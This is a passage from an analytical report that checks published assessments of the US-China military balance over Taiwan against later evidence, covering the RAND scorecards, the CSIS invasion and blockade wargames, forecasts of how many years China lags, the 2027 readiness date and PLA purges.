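Most of the change between those two studies probably came from Chinese forces. The 2015 study is a useful check because it applies the same method to 2003 and 2010, which are close to the dates of the earlier work. In 2003 China had about 335 short-range missiles, and many of them would have missed a runway by hundreds of meters. By 2010 it had more than 1,000, the best of them accurate to within about ten meters. Any reasonable model of runway attack would show the 2010 force doing much more damage.

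Differences in scope explain more of the change between 2009 and 2015. The earlier studies centered on Taiwan and its defenses. In 2015, Heginbotham and colleagues deliberately left out Taiwanese forces and compared only American and Chinese ones. The apparent steady decline across the conclusions of 2000, 2009 and 2015 therefore comes partly from comparing answers to different questions. The three studies are also not independent opinions, because Shlapak worked on all of them and Orletsky reviewed the third.

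### Training, leadership and will

McNaugher (2016), in *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard and China's Military Power*, reviewed the RAND study alongside a book by the political scientist Roger Cliff. He thought both were excellent, but that Cliff's was a necessary corrective to analysts' habit of counting things. Cliff examined the PLA's doctrine, training, leadership and culture to judge whether it could use its new weapons well. He concluded that the PLA's organization discouraged the flexibility and independence that modern operations need. The PLA also had not fought a serious war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

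Cliff cut China's estimated effectiveness by 20 percent to allow for these weaknesses. He found that the United States and Taiwan together could stop an invasion without striking bases on the Chinese mainland, a slightly more hopeful result than RAND's. McNaugher suggests that the deduction may explain the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because RAND's air combat model had already made a larger deduction, setting Chinese capability at 70 percent of American capability. In most other areas RAND made little or no such allowance, but Cliff also counted Taiwan's forces, and either difference could matter as much as the other. The two works aren't fully independent, since Cliff was one of the RAND study's reviewers before publication.

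Heginbotham and colleagues acknowledge that they took only limited account of training, and they expect the United States to do somewhat better in most areas than the ratings suggest. They say the omission matters most for the early years, when Chinese training was much worse. If so, the 1996 ratings overstate China's relative strength, and China improved more between 1996 and 2017 than the scorecards show.

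Some of the ratings cannot be checked against later counts. So little public information exists about cyberwarfare and attacks on satellites that the researchers rated those areas by judgment alone, and the capabilities that matter most are secret. The air combat rating depends on how many enemy aircraft each American fighter shoots down per flight, which nobody has measured against modern Chinese pilots. Other assumptions are easier to test in peacetime. The Air Force can time its crews repairing a practice runway, and missile defenses can be tested against targets, though neither test reproduces dozens of missiles arriving at once.

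The models take political choices as given. The Taiwan ratings assume that Japan lets American forces fight from its bases, that China is willing to attack those bases, and that an American president allows strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the 2017 model, with American fighters based mainly as far from Taiwan as Guam, attacks on Chinese air bases cut the number of fighter wings needed to win in a week from seven to about five. A president who feared nuclear escalation might forbid those attacks. If Japan closed its bases during a war, that war would not test the Taiwan ratings.

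## What wargames of a Taiwan conflict can and cannot predict

RAND's scorecards rate each operation separately, and the 2015 study suggested building one model to connect them. Eric Heginbotham, who led that study, later helped design a wargame that connects them. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe the game in *The First Battle of the Next War*. They built it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and ran it 24 times. In the game, China invades Taiwan in 2026. The figure of 22 runs in some accounts matches Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, published in August 2022, when the project was still under way.

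### How the 2023 game worked

The players moved counters across a map of the western Pacific divided into hexagons 600 kilometers wide. One counter might represent 24 fighters or four submarines. The players fought the ground war on a second map, of Taiwan alone, with hexagons 30 kilometers wide. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, so a group could get through about three weeks of war in one day of play. But players gave orders for a whole turn at a time, so they could not react on the second day of a turn to what had happened on the first.

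Rules, dice and tables determined the outcome of combat, and the umpires worked from a 70-page rulebook. Cancian and colleagues based some rules on history. In the game, for example, China lands troops and supplies at the rate American forces achieved at Normandy and Okinawa, or alternatively at the slower British rate in the Falklands. Where they found no good historical parallel, they multiplied together estimates of how well each weapon works.

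Cancian and colleagues' rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles shows the second method. They assumed that 15 percent of the missiles fail. The target ship fires two interceptors at each of the others, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, so 9 percent get past both. Jamming and close-in defenses stop 70 percent of those, and 10 percent of the remainder miss. About 2 percent of the missiles fired therefore hit the ship (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.30 × 0.90). They then allowed a 5 percent chance that the attacker blunders badly and the same for the defender, and in the finished rule an average of 7.4 percent of missiles hit.

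In real attacks, missiles have hit ships much more often than the designers assumed. The designers cite a 2020 study of attacks since 1967, in which 34 of 124 missiles, or 27 percent, hit ships that were alert and defending themselves. They kept their lower rate as the standard assumption and used 25 percent in some runs.

They did the same for other uncertain assumptions. The *base case* is the value they thought most likely, and an *excursion case* is a less likely but plausible one. They identified 25 such assumptions, which give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations even with only two values each. They played the base scenario three times and used the other runs for excursions, usually changing several assumptions at once.

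### Results and losses

In every run of the wargame, Chinese missiles destroy most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, and Chinese troops get ashore. China then has to capture a port or airfield and keep it working before American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles sink the ships that supply the landing force. In two of the three base runs, the troops ashore ran out of supplies within 10 days. In the third they took the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it.

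Pessimistic scenarios changed assumptions in China's favor, and optimistic ones changed them in Taiwan's. In one run, Taiwan fought alone. In another, named Ragnarok, the designers looked for conditions under which China could beat the United States.

| Scenario | Runs | Result | Chinese combat troops ashore at the end | Aircraft lost (US / Japan / China) | Ships lost (US / Japan / China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
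| Base | 3 | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate leaning against China | 30,000 | 270 / 112 / 155 | 17 / 26 / 138 |
| Pessimistic | 17 to 19 | 3 Chinese defeats and 12 stalemates listed | 43,000 | 484 / 161 / 327 | 14 / 14 / 113 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 2 Chinese defeats | 22,000 | 200 / 90 / 18 | 8 / 16 / 129 |
| Taiwan alone | 1 | Chinese victory after 10 weeks | 165,000 | 0 / 0 / 240 | 0 / 0 / 34 |
| Ragnarok | 1 | Chinese victory | – | – | 62 / – / – |

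The report gives the number of pessimistic runs as 19 in one place and 18 in another, but the outcomes it lists add up to 15, and a total of 24 runs would require 17 pessimistic ones. Whichever count is right, China won none of these runs outright, though it was heading toward victory in three when play stopped. Some of the report's loss figures also differ between its text and tables.

The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every run of the base scenario. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground, mostly because China hit crowded bases with missiles. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* (2023) put troop losses in the base scenario at 3,200 for the United States and 10,000 for China.

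### The assumptions that decided the games

Cancian and colleagues concluded that China would probably fail if four conditions held: Taiwan resists, the United States joins the fight within days and at full strength, American forces can fight from their bases in Japan, and those forces have enough long-range, air-launched anti-ship missiles. The games provide much stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

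The designers assumed that Taiwan would resist, so the results don't show whether it would. They left out Taiwanese morale because there would be no game to play if Taiwan surrendered. They did test hesitation, and China expanded its beachhead much faster when Taiwanese units outside the landing area did not move for the first half week.

In wargames without American participation, Chinese armor reached the president's palace in Taipei after ten weeks. When American forces held back for two weeks, China landed far more troops before it started losing ships in large numbers.

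There is less evidence on Japan. Japan seems to have refused the use of its bases only in the Ragnarok run, in which the designers also removed America's bombers. One run with two large changes cannot show how much either matters. The designers' reasoning about distance is more convincing than the run. Fighters from Guam would need tankers, which China could shoot down, and would spend most of each flight flying to Taiwan and back.

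The designers examined missiles most thoroughly. They estimated that in 2026 the United States would have about 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), its best weapon for attacking ships. American players fired all of them within a week in every run. The United States would also have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a similar missile designed for targets on land, but nobody outside the military could be sure whether it can hit moving ships. The base case assumes it can, to a limited extent, and every pessimistic run assumes it cannot. Three runs that changed only that assumption produced one clear Chinese defeat and two stalemates leaning against China, so removing the JASSM-ER's ability to hit moving ships made the war longer and harder without reversing the result.

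A rough calculation shows that the LRASM alone is not enough. Under the base rules, 5.6 percent of subsonic cruise missiles hit their targets. If that rate applied to the LRASM, 450 missiles would score about 25 hits, far fewer than the 138 ships China lost on average in the base runs. At the 25 percent rate, the same stock would score about 112 hits. The size of the American shortage therefore depends as much on how well Chinese ships defend themselves as on how many missiles the United States buys.

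### The assumed 2026 and the real one

The game's designers assumed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in order to study one, and said they took no position on how likely it was. China had not invaded by early December 2026, so their forecast of how an invasion would go remains untested. The forces and politics they assumed for 2026 can still be compared with the real ones, at least in part.

In the base case, the Philippines stays neutral, partly because President Rodrigo Duterte had turned away from Washington. His successor opened more sites to American forces in 2023, which makes the alternative scenario in which American aircraft fly from the Philippines more plausible. Cancian and colleagues point out, however, that countries often refuse in a crisis what they allowed in peacetime. They also noted that Joe Biden, who had repeatedly said the United States would defend Taiwan, might not be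 president in 2026. Their base case has the United States intervening immediately, a decision that would now be Donald Trump's.

One variation of the wargame gave China 50 percent more intermediate-range and hypersonic gliding missiles than the base case. The Pentagon's count of Chinese medium-range missiles, a category that only partly overlaps with these, more than quadrupled between its 2018 and 2024 reports. Unless the base case already included most of that growth, the real force may be larger than any the designers tested.

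The American missile stock is harder to check. The designers estimated it from budget documents, which show how many missiles the Pentagon plans to buy but not how many it has left, and allowed for the two years it takes to build a missile. Their estimate would be too high if the United States has since fired or sold missiles without replacing them, and too low if Congress paid for more. Anyone who obtained the actual LRASM figure could compare it with their estimate of 450, and with the roughly 900 needed to keep firing at the same rate for two weeks, the average length of the base campaigns. Whether the JASSM-ER can hit ships matters more, but a missile count would not show that.

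### The blockade games of 2025

The invasion game left out a blockade, which would be less risky for China militarily. CSIS published 26 blockade games on July 31, 2025. In the scenario in *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), Xi Jinping decides in 2028 to put pressure on Taiwan without invading. China's coast guard and maritime militia act first, boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for the island, as the designers explained at CSIS's *Report Launch*.

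The designers varied how much force each side would use. China's options ranged from these boardings to attacks on Taiwanese, Japanese and American targets, and Taiwan could either stay passive or try to break the blockade by force, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025).

Cancian and Heginbotham report that China could cause serious hardship, especially by cutting off Taiwan's energy. But they found no easy and safe option for Beijing, because a blockade creates pressure to escalate, which both sides would struggle to contain and which could end in a large war. In the report's summary, they warn of possibly the greatest naval battles since World War II.

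Most of the blockade claims are harder to score than the invasion result, because they concern only what a blockade "could" lead to. The energy claim is easier to score, because Taiwan's fuel stocks and daily consumption can be measured and used to calculate how long the island could last without deliveries.

### Classified games in which the United States loses

Officials and analysts who have seen the Pentagon's own games usually describe much worse results. In 2019 David Ochmanek of RAND said when the United States fights Russia and China in the games, it "gets its ass handed to it." Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, a senior Air Force planner, said in March 2021 that the trend over more than a decade of Air Force games was "not just that we were losing, but we were losing faster." General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that in another game the American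 way of fighting had "failed miserably."

The public sees only fragments of these games. The Washington Times (2023) explained that the military keeps the results secret to avoid revealing its weaknesses to China, although organizers have said that China often wins. In one secret game, however, the United States could win but risked nuclear war by doing so, according to a press report that Cancian and colleagues cite.

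The CSIS designers offer several explanations for the difference, which they call informed guesses because they could not see the secret games in full. One is that the Pentagon often sets games as much as 20 years ahead, to help decide which weapons to buy, while CSIS set its game about four years ahead. If China is gaining on the United States, as RAND's scorecards suggest, a later war should go worse for Washington.

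A game's length also affects its result. Many official games cover only the first few days, after China has struck but before American reinforcements arrive. An observer who stopped a game of CSIS's base scenario after one turn would have seen Taiwan's air force and navy mostly destroyed and Chinese troops ashore, and might well have reported a defeat.

Wargames also differ in what they count as losing. CSIS scored only whether Taiwan stayed self-governing. An American commander who lost 270 aircraft and two carriers in two weeks could fairly call a run that met this standard a disaster. Accounts of the CSIS results also gave opposite messages. The executive summary reports that the defenders won most scenarios, while Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) presented the results as sobering for people who talk of defending the island by force.

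Wargames also differ in purpose. Many official games are stress tests, whose designers give the enemy every advantage to find out where American plans fail. Ochmanek later told The New Yorker that even the games the United States loses do not necessarily show how a war would unfold, and that their main purpose is to find weaknesses. Other games teach officers, and instructors have good reason to make them hard.

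The last explanation is that games settle combat differently. In many official games a panel of experts decides what happens, whereas CSIS used fixed rules. Cancian and colleagues also suspect that official modelers rely too much on secret data about individual weapons and so underestimate how slow and difficult an amphibious landing is. Secret data can be badly wrong. One missile hit 92 percent of the time in Air Force tests, but only 13 percent of the time when it was later used in Vietnam.

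These explanations are plausible, but they all favor the CSIS result, and at least one difference between the games counts against it. Hyten said that the American team in his game lost access to its networks almost immediately. The CSIS designers left out cyberattacks on American military command systems as beyond the project's scope. If China could cut off American networks that quickly in a real war, the CSIS result is too favorable to the United States, and its excursions would not reveal this because none of them included such an attack.

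### Whether the results are predictions

Cancian and colleagues write that the outcome of a single run of the CSIS wargame "is not predictive of the future" and that their loss figures illustrate what happened in the games. Task & Purpose nonetheless called the estimate of American casualties a "prediction," and Radio Free Asia wrote that the base scenario "predicts" losses.

A single run of a wargame can mislead. In one, the Chinese player tried to defend China's own coast while invading Taiwan and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. Anyone who had played only that game would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. The three base runs used identical assumptions, yet American aircraft losses ranged from 168 to 372. The two optimistic runs averaged 200, which is within that range, so their lower losses could be due to chance or the players' choices rather than the optimistic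 assumptions.

The share of games each side won depends on which scenarios the designers chose and how often they ran them, so it isn't a probability of victory either. They ran many pessimistic scenarios to see whether their first result would survive bad luck, but they ran the scenario in which Taiwan fights alone only once. If they had run it 30 times, China would have won most of the games.

Specialists disagree about how much a wargame can show. Ed McGrady, a game designer, argues that wargames work best as storytelling, not analysis. Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject, wants games to raise questions that exercises and mathematics then answer. Jon Compton, whose approach CSIS followed, thinks designers can use games to analyze a military problem if they base the rules on evidence and play each game many times.

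The main conclusion of the CSIS report is a forecast, whatever the method behind it. The report says that China is "unlikely to succeed" if four conditions hold, and it uses this forecast to recommend which missiles Washington should buy first. If all four conditions held and Taiwan still fell, that would be some evidence against the forecast, though not decisive.

One of the four conditions, that the United States have "enough" missiles, is so vague that it weakens even that test. If China won, a defender of the forecast could always say that the United States had too few. Setting the number beforehand, at the base case's 450 LRASMs and 3,650 JASSM-ERs, would prevent this.

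### Findings that can be checked without a war

Some of the CSIS findings come from the rules and inputs, and would be the same if nobody had played. For example, Cancian and colleagues say they calculated, rather than learned from play, that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan. Such findings are easier to test than those that come from play. Analysts can compare missile counts with the area of the airfields, and satellite images show whether Japan and the United States are building more aircraft shelters. The designers estimated that 400 more shelters would cost $2.4 billion.

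The shortage of US anti-ship missiles can be seen without a wargame, by comparing the number of missiles in stock with the number of target ships. The week in which the United States would run out depends on the players' choices. Recent wars have also provided evidence on how fast armies use missiles and how often defenders stop them.

The finding that the US depends on Japanese bases is among the safest because it follows from geography. RAND's scorecards pointed the same way, but Heginbotham worked on both studies and the CSIS game drew on RAND's work for its air and submarine rules, so the agreement partly reflects one analyst's view.

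Wargames usually predict the direction of an assumption's effect more reliably than its size. Many of these directions are obvious, such as a late American entry helping China, but others are more informative. When ship defenses worked badly on both sides, Taiwan benefited, because China had many more ships exposed to missiles. Sending American carriers forward before the war to deter China increased American losses, because the carriers started the fighting within range of Chinese missiles. Better American pilots and fighters made little difference in the optimistic runs, because the two sides seldom fought in the air.

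The players' choices provided another kind of information. In 21 of the 24 runs, the Chinese team landed in southern Taiwan because about 46 percent of Taiwan's battalions defend the north. American planners also chose the south when they considered invading the island in 1944. The runs therefore offer a forecast that China would land in the south, and Chinese exercises and military writing could provide some evidence for or against it.

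### Players, sponsors and selective release

The people playing China were not Chinese commanders. Military Times described the participants as retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials. Cancian and colleagues answer that they used many different players, including outsiders who tried strategies the staff had not thought of, and that the rules limited the effect of any one player's opinions. This addresses doubts about the players' skill better than doubts about whether they shared China's motives. The teams acted as military commanders, not heads of government, so no player had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons or to stop the war after losing two carriers.

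The staff also had more influence than the emphasis on rules suggests. They gave each team an operations officer from the project, sometimes played extra turns after the outside players had left, and judged the final outcome themselves. According to the summary, the same rules applied from the first run to the last, but a later chapter describes slight changes, which the designers justify by saying that players' expertise had improved the models.

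The CSIS games seem to have less of a conflict of interest than most because their funders, unlike a military service, have no weapons programs to protect. Cancian and Heginbotham acknowledge a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation, which also funded the blockade games with help from the Diane Davis Spencer Foundation. Cancian and colleagues complain that many reported results of secret games favor programs the agency running the game already supports. Ochmanek's remark, for instance, appeared in a Breaking Defense article whose headline offered a $24 billion fix. Hinote warned that the United States would lose quickly if its military did not change course, and by September 2022 he was describing a game that had gone better once the Air Force added new methods. Both men may have been right, but the people who told the public about the defeats were also proposing remedies.

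The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (2023) praised CSIS for making its methods, assumptions and results public. Some of the models, however, must stay private until they pass a security review, because one of the designers holds a clearance. The designers also used an unpublished paper, which they offered to readers on request, to explain why they judged that the JASSM-ER could hit ships. Outsiders can still see how the results changed without this assumption, but they cannot see this kind of effect in any of the games that Hinote, Hyten and Ochmanek described.

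## Claims about years behind and dates for war

Officials and think tanks often describe the military balance by stating how many years China is behind the United States, or the date by which China will be ready to attack Taiwan.

### The 2003 task force

In May 2003 a panel of former officials, officers and scholars judged that China was "at least two decades behind the United States" in military technology and capability. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, chaired the panel, and the Council on Foreign Relations published its findings as *Chinese Military Power* (2003). The panel forecast that if the United States kept investing heavily in its forces, the balance, both globally and in Asia, was "likely to remain decisively in America's favor beyond the next twenty years."

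Those twenty years ended in 2023, and the global half of the forecast has held up well. The panel did not expect China to become a globally committed military power in that time, and the Pentagon's 2025 report confirms only two Chinese military sites abroad, a base in Djibouti and a logistics and training center in Cambodia.

The half of the forecast about Asia looks wrong. No war has tested it, but RAND's ratings for a Taiwan war in 2017 and the 2024 commission's findings on the western Pacific don't fit the word "decisively." The forecast's condition doesn't excuse this, because American military spending stayed far above China's throughout. A defender could still argue that much of the money went to wars in Iraq and Afghanistan instead of to forces suited to the Pacific.

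The panel wrote that judgments about China's forces in 2008 could be fairly well informed but that similar judgments about 2018 would be "highly speculative." It still included a forecast for 2023 in its main finding. One member, Richard D'Amato, wrote separately that the analysis of Taiwan should look only five to ten years ahead.

The panel's list of warning signs has held up better. It named 13 developments that would show China moving beyond its priorities at the time, including an effort to acquire aircraft carriers, a proven ability to disable American satellites, and a large increase in warheads on intercontinental missiles. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and commissioned a carrier in 2012, and its warhead numbers rose sharply after 2019. Anyone following the list would have had reason to shorten the twenty-year forecast about halfway through the period.

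### Five areas with different gaps

The figure of two decades covered everything from missiles to pilot training, and those areas have since moved at very different speeds.

China advanced fastest in missiles. In 2003 the task force counted 350 to 400 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan and thought the number could pass 600 by 2010. By then China had more than 1,000. The task force had at least named short-range missiles as a possible exception to its general verdict. According to Erickson, the Pentagon now says that China has the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver and fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

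The change at sea was nearly as large. The task force thought the navies of Southeast Asia could keep China's navy out of the South China Sea if they could work together. At the time, China's most advanced destroyers were Russian-built. By the end of 2022, Chinese yards had built 8 large cruisers and 25 destroyers of a single modern class. China now also has military bases across the Spratly and Paracel islands.

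Submarine counts can mislead. China had 69 submarines in 2003 and about 60 in 2022, but the fleet improved. In 2003 the only missile submarine stayed in port, the navy had had little success operating its five nuclear attack submarines, and only seven of the diesel boats were of recent types. By 2015 about two-thirds of the attack submarines were modern. The task force also thought China was unlikely to launch its next missile submarine, the Type 094, before 2010. The class was operational by about 2010, and a submarine needs years of trials after its launch, so the forecast was too late. American submarines still appeared well ahead in RAND's model for 2017.

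The gap in jet engines closed slowly. In 2003, China's best fighters used Russian engines. In 2019, Chinese engineers still could not explain why their most advanced engines exploded in ground tests, according to Mauro Gilli, a military technology specialist at ETH Zurich. A more recent commentary in 19FortyFive describes Chinese engines as improving but still behind.

Combat experience is the one area where China may have fallen further back. In 1989 nearly every senior commander in its air force had fought in the Korean War, but by 1995 they had all retired. China has fought no major war since 1979. Training can make up for some of this, but in 2003 China's best pilots flew about 130 hours a year, compared with 225 for American pilots and 180 for Taiwan's. It's unclear how much American experience would help, because most of it since 2003 has been against enemies without a modern navy or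 air force.

### "Hollow" or good enough?

The twenty-year figure was already in use before the task force met. *China's Hollow Military*, a 1999 Brookings article by Bates Gill and Michael O'Hanlon, put China's forces "at least a couple of decades" behind in almost every respect. They thought China would need at least twenty years before it could significantly challenge the United States and its allies in East Asia. Admiral Dennis Blair, the new commander of American forces in the Pacific, had said much the same.

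Some of their supporting figures did not hold up. They dismissed China's short-range missiles partly because these would usually miss by several football fields, but by 2010 the best were accurate to within about ten meters. They also expected the United States to have bought 300 fifth-generation fighters by 2005, and China to have perhaps 150 fourth-generation ones. The Chinese figure was reasonable, since the task force counted more than 100 in 2003, but the American one was much too high. The Pentagon stopped buying F-22s at 187, and F-35 production had not begun by 2005. A forecast of a gap can fail because the leader falls short of its plans, even if the analyst has judged the rival correctly.

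James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, and Carl Ford replied in *China's Military* (The National Interest, 1999) that comparing the two militaries directly was misleading. They argued that China needed only enough force to intimidate Taiwan and keep the United States from intervening quickly, not enough to win an all-out war. American forces had commitments all over the world, while China could concentrate its spending close to home, where it was "its own forward base."

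They also defended a Pentagon report from that year, which expected that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2005 would be very difficult but would probably succeed if no other country intervened and Beijing accepted the costs. Gill and O'Hanlon (1999), in *China's Military, Take 3*, answered that China could carry only about 20,000 troops across the strait at a time, against 250,000 on the island. In the major landings of the Second World War, the attackers had usually outnumbered the defenders locally by at least two to one. The absence of an invasion in 2005 doesn't show whether the Pentagon was right, because its report described what China could do if it chose.

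Gill and O'Hanlon's main forecast came close. Their twenty-year period ended in 2019, and by RAND's ratings China had the advantage in attacks on American bases and ships near Taiwan by 2017, which implies a date error of about −2 years. In June 2019, CNAS warned that American forces might be close to losing their technological edge. Lilley and Ford claimed too early that the PLA was already "close to being good enough," since RAND's ratings for 2003 still gave the United States a major advantage in the contest over its air bases. But whether the PLA was good enough was a better measure than a comparison of total forces, because China became a serious challenger near its own coast long before it matched the United States overall.

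### Why copying advanced weapons is hard

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that countries that started late could once close a lag quickly by copying the leader, but no longer can. They compare Germany's effort to match British battleships before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany built a ship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, while China was struggling to build a fighter comparable to the F-22 despite foreign investment, extensive trade and industrial espionage.

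They attribute the difference to complexity. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview by Gady (2019), gives the details. A modern aircraft has hundreds of thousands of components, and an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight variation in the width of a cooling hole can destroy an engine. Stolen blueprints leave out much of the necessary knowledge, which is spread among thousands of engineers and workers who learned it on the job. Money does not quickly replace that experience. China had worked on this type of fighter engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade.

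The argument has held up fairly well for the J-20. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then head of US air forces in the Pacific, said in 2023 that it was not "a dominating aircraft" compared with American ones, as quoted in The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Might Be a Flying 'Paper Tiger'*. He also said that China had stolen most of its technology from the United States. If he was right, the J-20 fits the Gillis' theory, because stolen technology let China build a stealth fighter but not one equal to American fighters.

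The theory is less useful for judging the overall balance, because a rival can build a different kind of weapon instead of copying the leader's. Complexity protects the leader only in weapons where top performance decides the fight. The DF-21D anti-ship missile did not copy any American weapon. When Gady pointed out that such missiles are cheap compared with a $13 billion carrier, Mauro Gilli called the objection valid but replied that China was building carriers and fighters too, which suggested that it didn't think missiles were enough. He also said in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away," partly because reliable drones were harder to build than people assumed. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers.

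### Three meanings of "years behind"

A Council on Foreign Relations panel wrote that China's military was two decades *behind* that of the United States. The headline of the Council's press release, *Chinese Military At Least Two Decades Away from Rivaling U.S. Forces* (2003), changed this into an estimate of how long China would need to catch up. These are different measures, since a country that is twenty years behind could catch up in ten years or never.

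Aircraft carriers show how widely the possible answers can differ. China's newest, the Fujian, launches planes with electromagnetic catapults. The first American carrier to do so, the USS Gerald R. Ford, entered service in July 2017, and the Fujian followed in November 2025. Measured by when each country first put this technology into service, China is about eight years behind.

Measured by ships in service, China has 3 carriers and the United States has 11.

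China would need eight more aircraft carriers to match the American fleet, assuming that fleet stays at 11. China has commissioned a carrier about every six and a half years, and at that pace eight more would take 52 years. At one every 20 months, the pace needed to have nine by 2035, they would take about 13 years. Erickson notes that the Fujian took ten years to build, so the faster pace would require several ships under construction at once.

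Eight years, eight ships and 13 to 52 years are all reasonable estimates of how far China is behind in aircraft carriers, but none of them accounts for quality. The Fujian burns conventional fuel, while the United States has had nuclear-powered carriers since 1961, and American crews have far more practice at flying from carriers. An analyst who reports one number should say what it measures, because otherwise someone scoring the claim can't calculate how far off its date was.

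### The 2027 date

Claims that China will attack Taiwan by a certain year often combine three separate things. *Readiness* is whether the PLA could carry out the operation, *intention* is whether China's leaders want to use force and under what circumstances, and a *decision* is an order to attack. Satellite images and budgets give some evidence of readiness, but intention is much harder to observe, and a decision may not exist until shortly before an attack.

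The 2027 date began as a military modernization goal that the Chinese Communist Party announced in October 2020, timed to the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who was about to retire as head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years," which meant by March 2027. Many accounts treated his remark as a forecast of war, though he did not say that China would invade by then. Three months later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that China had little intention of seizing Taiwan soon and did not yet have the capability.

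In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had instructed the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. The public has not seen the order, so outsiders have to rely on officials who say they have intelligence about it. Xi reportedly told President Biden in November 2023 that China had no plans for military action in 2027 or 2035, but this is weak evidence because a leader with such plans would say the same.

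Official statements since then have mostly concerned readiness. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, China thinks that its forces will be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Erickson lists the three abilities that this goal requires:

- to defeat Taiwan and the United States at an acceptable cost
- to offset American strategic strengths, partly with nuclear weapons
- to control escalation and keep other countries from joining in

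The Pentagon was describing China's expectations, not judging that China will succeed. It also reported that the PLA would struggle to coordinate missile strikes among its services quickly enough, and that an invasion would be one of the most difficult operations it could attempt. Erickson calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint" because China has further goals for 2035 and 2049.

The US intelligence community published its annual threat assessment in March 2026. ODNI describes it as focusing mainly on threats over the next year. That period ends around March 2027, about nine months before the PLA's deadline, so even if all the assessment's forecasts proved correct, they would not show whether the PLA will be ready at the end of 2027.

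At least one prominent forecast of war has passed its date. In January 2023 General Mike Minihan, who ran the US Air Force's transport and tanker fleet, wrote to his officers, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." He added that he hoped he was wrong, and the two countries did not go to war that year. As of early December 2026, Davidson's six-year period has about three months left, and the PLA has almost thirteen months left to meet its own goal.

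If China has not attacked by the end of 2027, that alone will not show whether it was ready, because it may have been ready and chosen not to. Judging its readiness would require evidence about each of the three abilities, and only Chinese leaders know what they would consider an "acceptable cost". The best available test is probably to record now which weaknesses the Pentagon lists, then check whether later exercises and reports show that China has fixed them.

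### Purges and corruption

The 2003 task force defined capability as weapons plus the ability to train with them, supply them and use them. Counts of missiles and ships cover only the weapons. Since 2023, a wave of investigations in China has provided some rare evidence about the rest.

According to Erickson's accounts of the 2025 Pentagon report, the removals have reached every service and every regional command. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has been affected most. In 2023 Xi replaced its two top leaders with officers from the navy and the air force, and later removed the new commander. Defense Minister Li Shangfu lost his post in October 2023 and his party membership the following June. Investigators have also pursued the heads of companies that make missiles, aircraft and ships.

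Two cases affected equipment directly. The lids on some missile silos malfunctioned, so a count of finished silos would have included some that might not have been able to launch missiles. The Pentagon thought the investigation had probably led to repairs. The first submarine of the new Zhou class may have sunk beside its pier while preparing for sea trials, possibly because of corruption in procurement. In March 2024 General He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, complained about poor equipment and false reports to senior leaders. Xi later removed him too. False reports matter for the 2027 goal because Xi may not know how ready his forces are.

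The Pentagon judged that the purges very likely cause short-term disruption but could eventually produce a more disciplined and capable force. It gave no date for the improvement. Erickson argues that a military in real disarray could not build, deploy and exercise on the scale that China does. This is a strong argument about Chinese industry but a weaker one about combat, because shipyards can keep delivering ships while commanders are afraid to report problems, and large exercises can follow a script.

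The purges continued after the period the Pentagon covered. On January 24, 2026, China's Defense Ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer under Xi. Zhang had fought in the border war with Vietnam and was one of the few top PLA leaders left with combat experience.

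## How similar assessments fared when events tested them

No war has tested the assessments of Taiwan, but events have tested others that used the same methods. Four cases have results clear enough to examine: the Soviet missile force of 1961, the Gulf War of 1991, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the American war with Iran in 2026. The first three are famous because forecasters got them wrong, so this sample can show how assessments fail but not how often.

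### The missile gap

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. It had four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The forecast was 35 to 50 times the actual number, a proportionally far larger error than any in the official forecasts of China's arsenal.

The forecast comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies, which the State Department later published. The agencies had watched Soviet missile tests but knew little about deployment, so they calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases and judged how fast a government with that aim would build them. The head of Air Force intelligence, who believed the Soviets wanted outright superiority, forecast 640 missiles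 on launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450.

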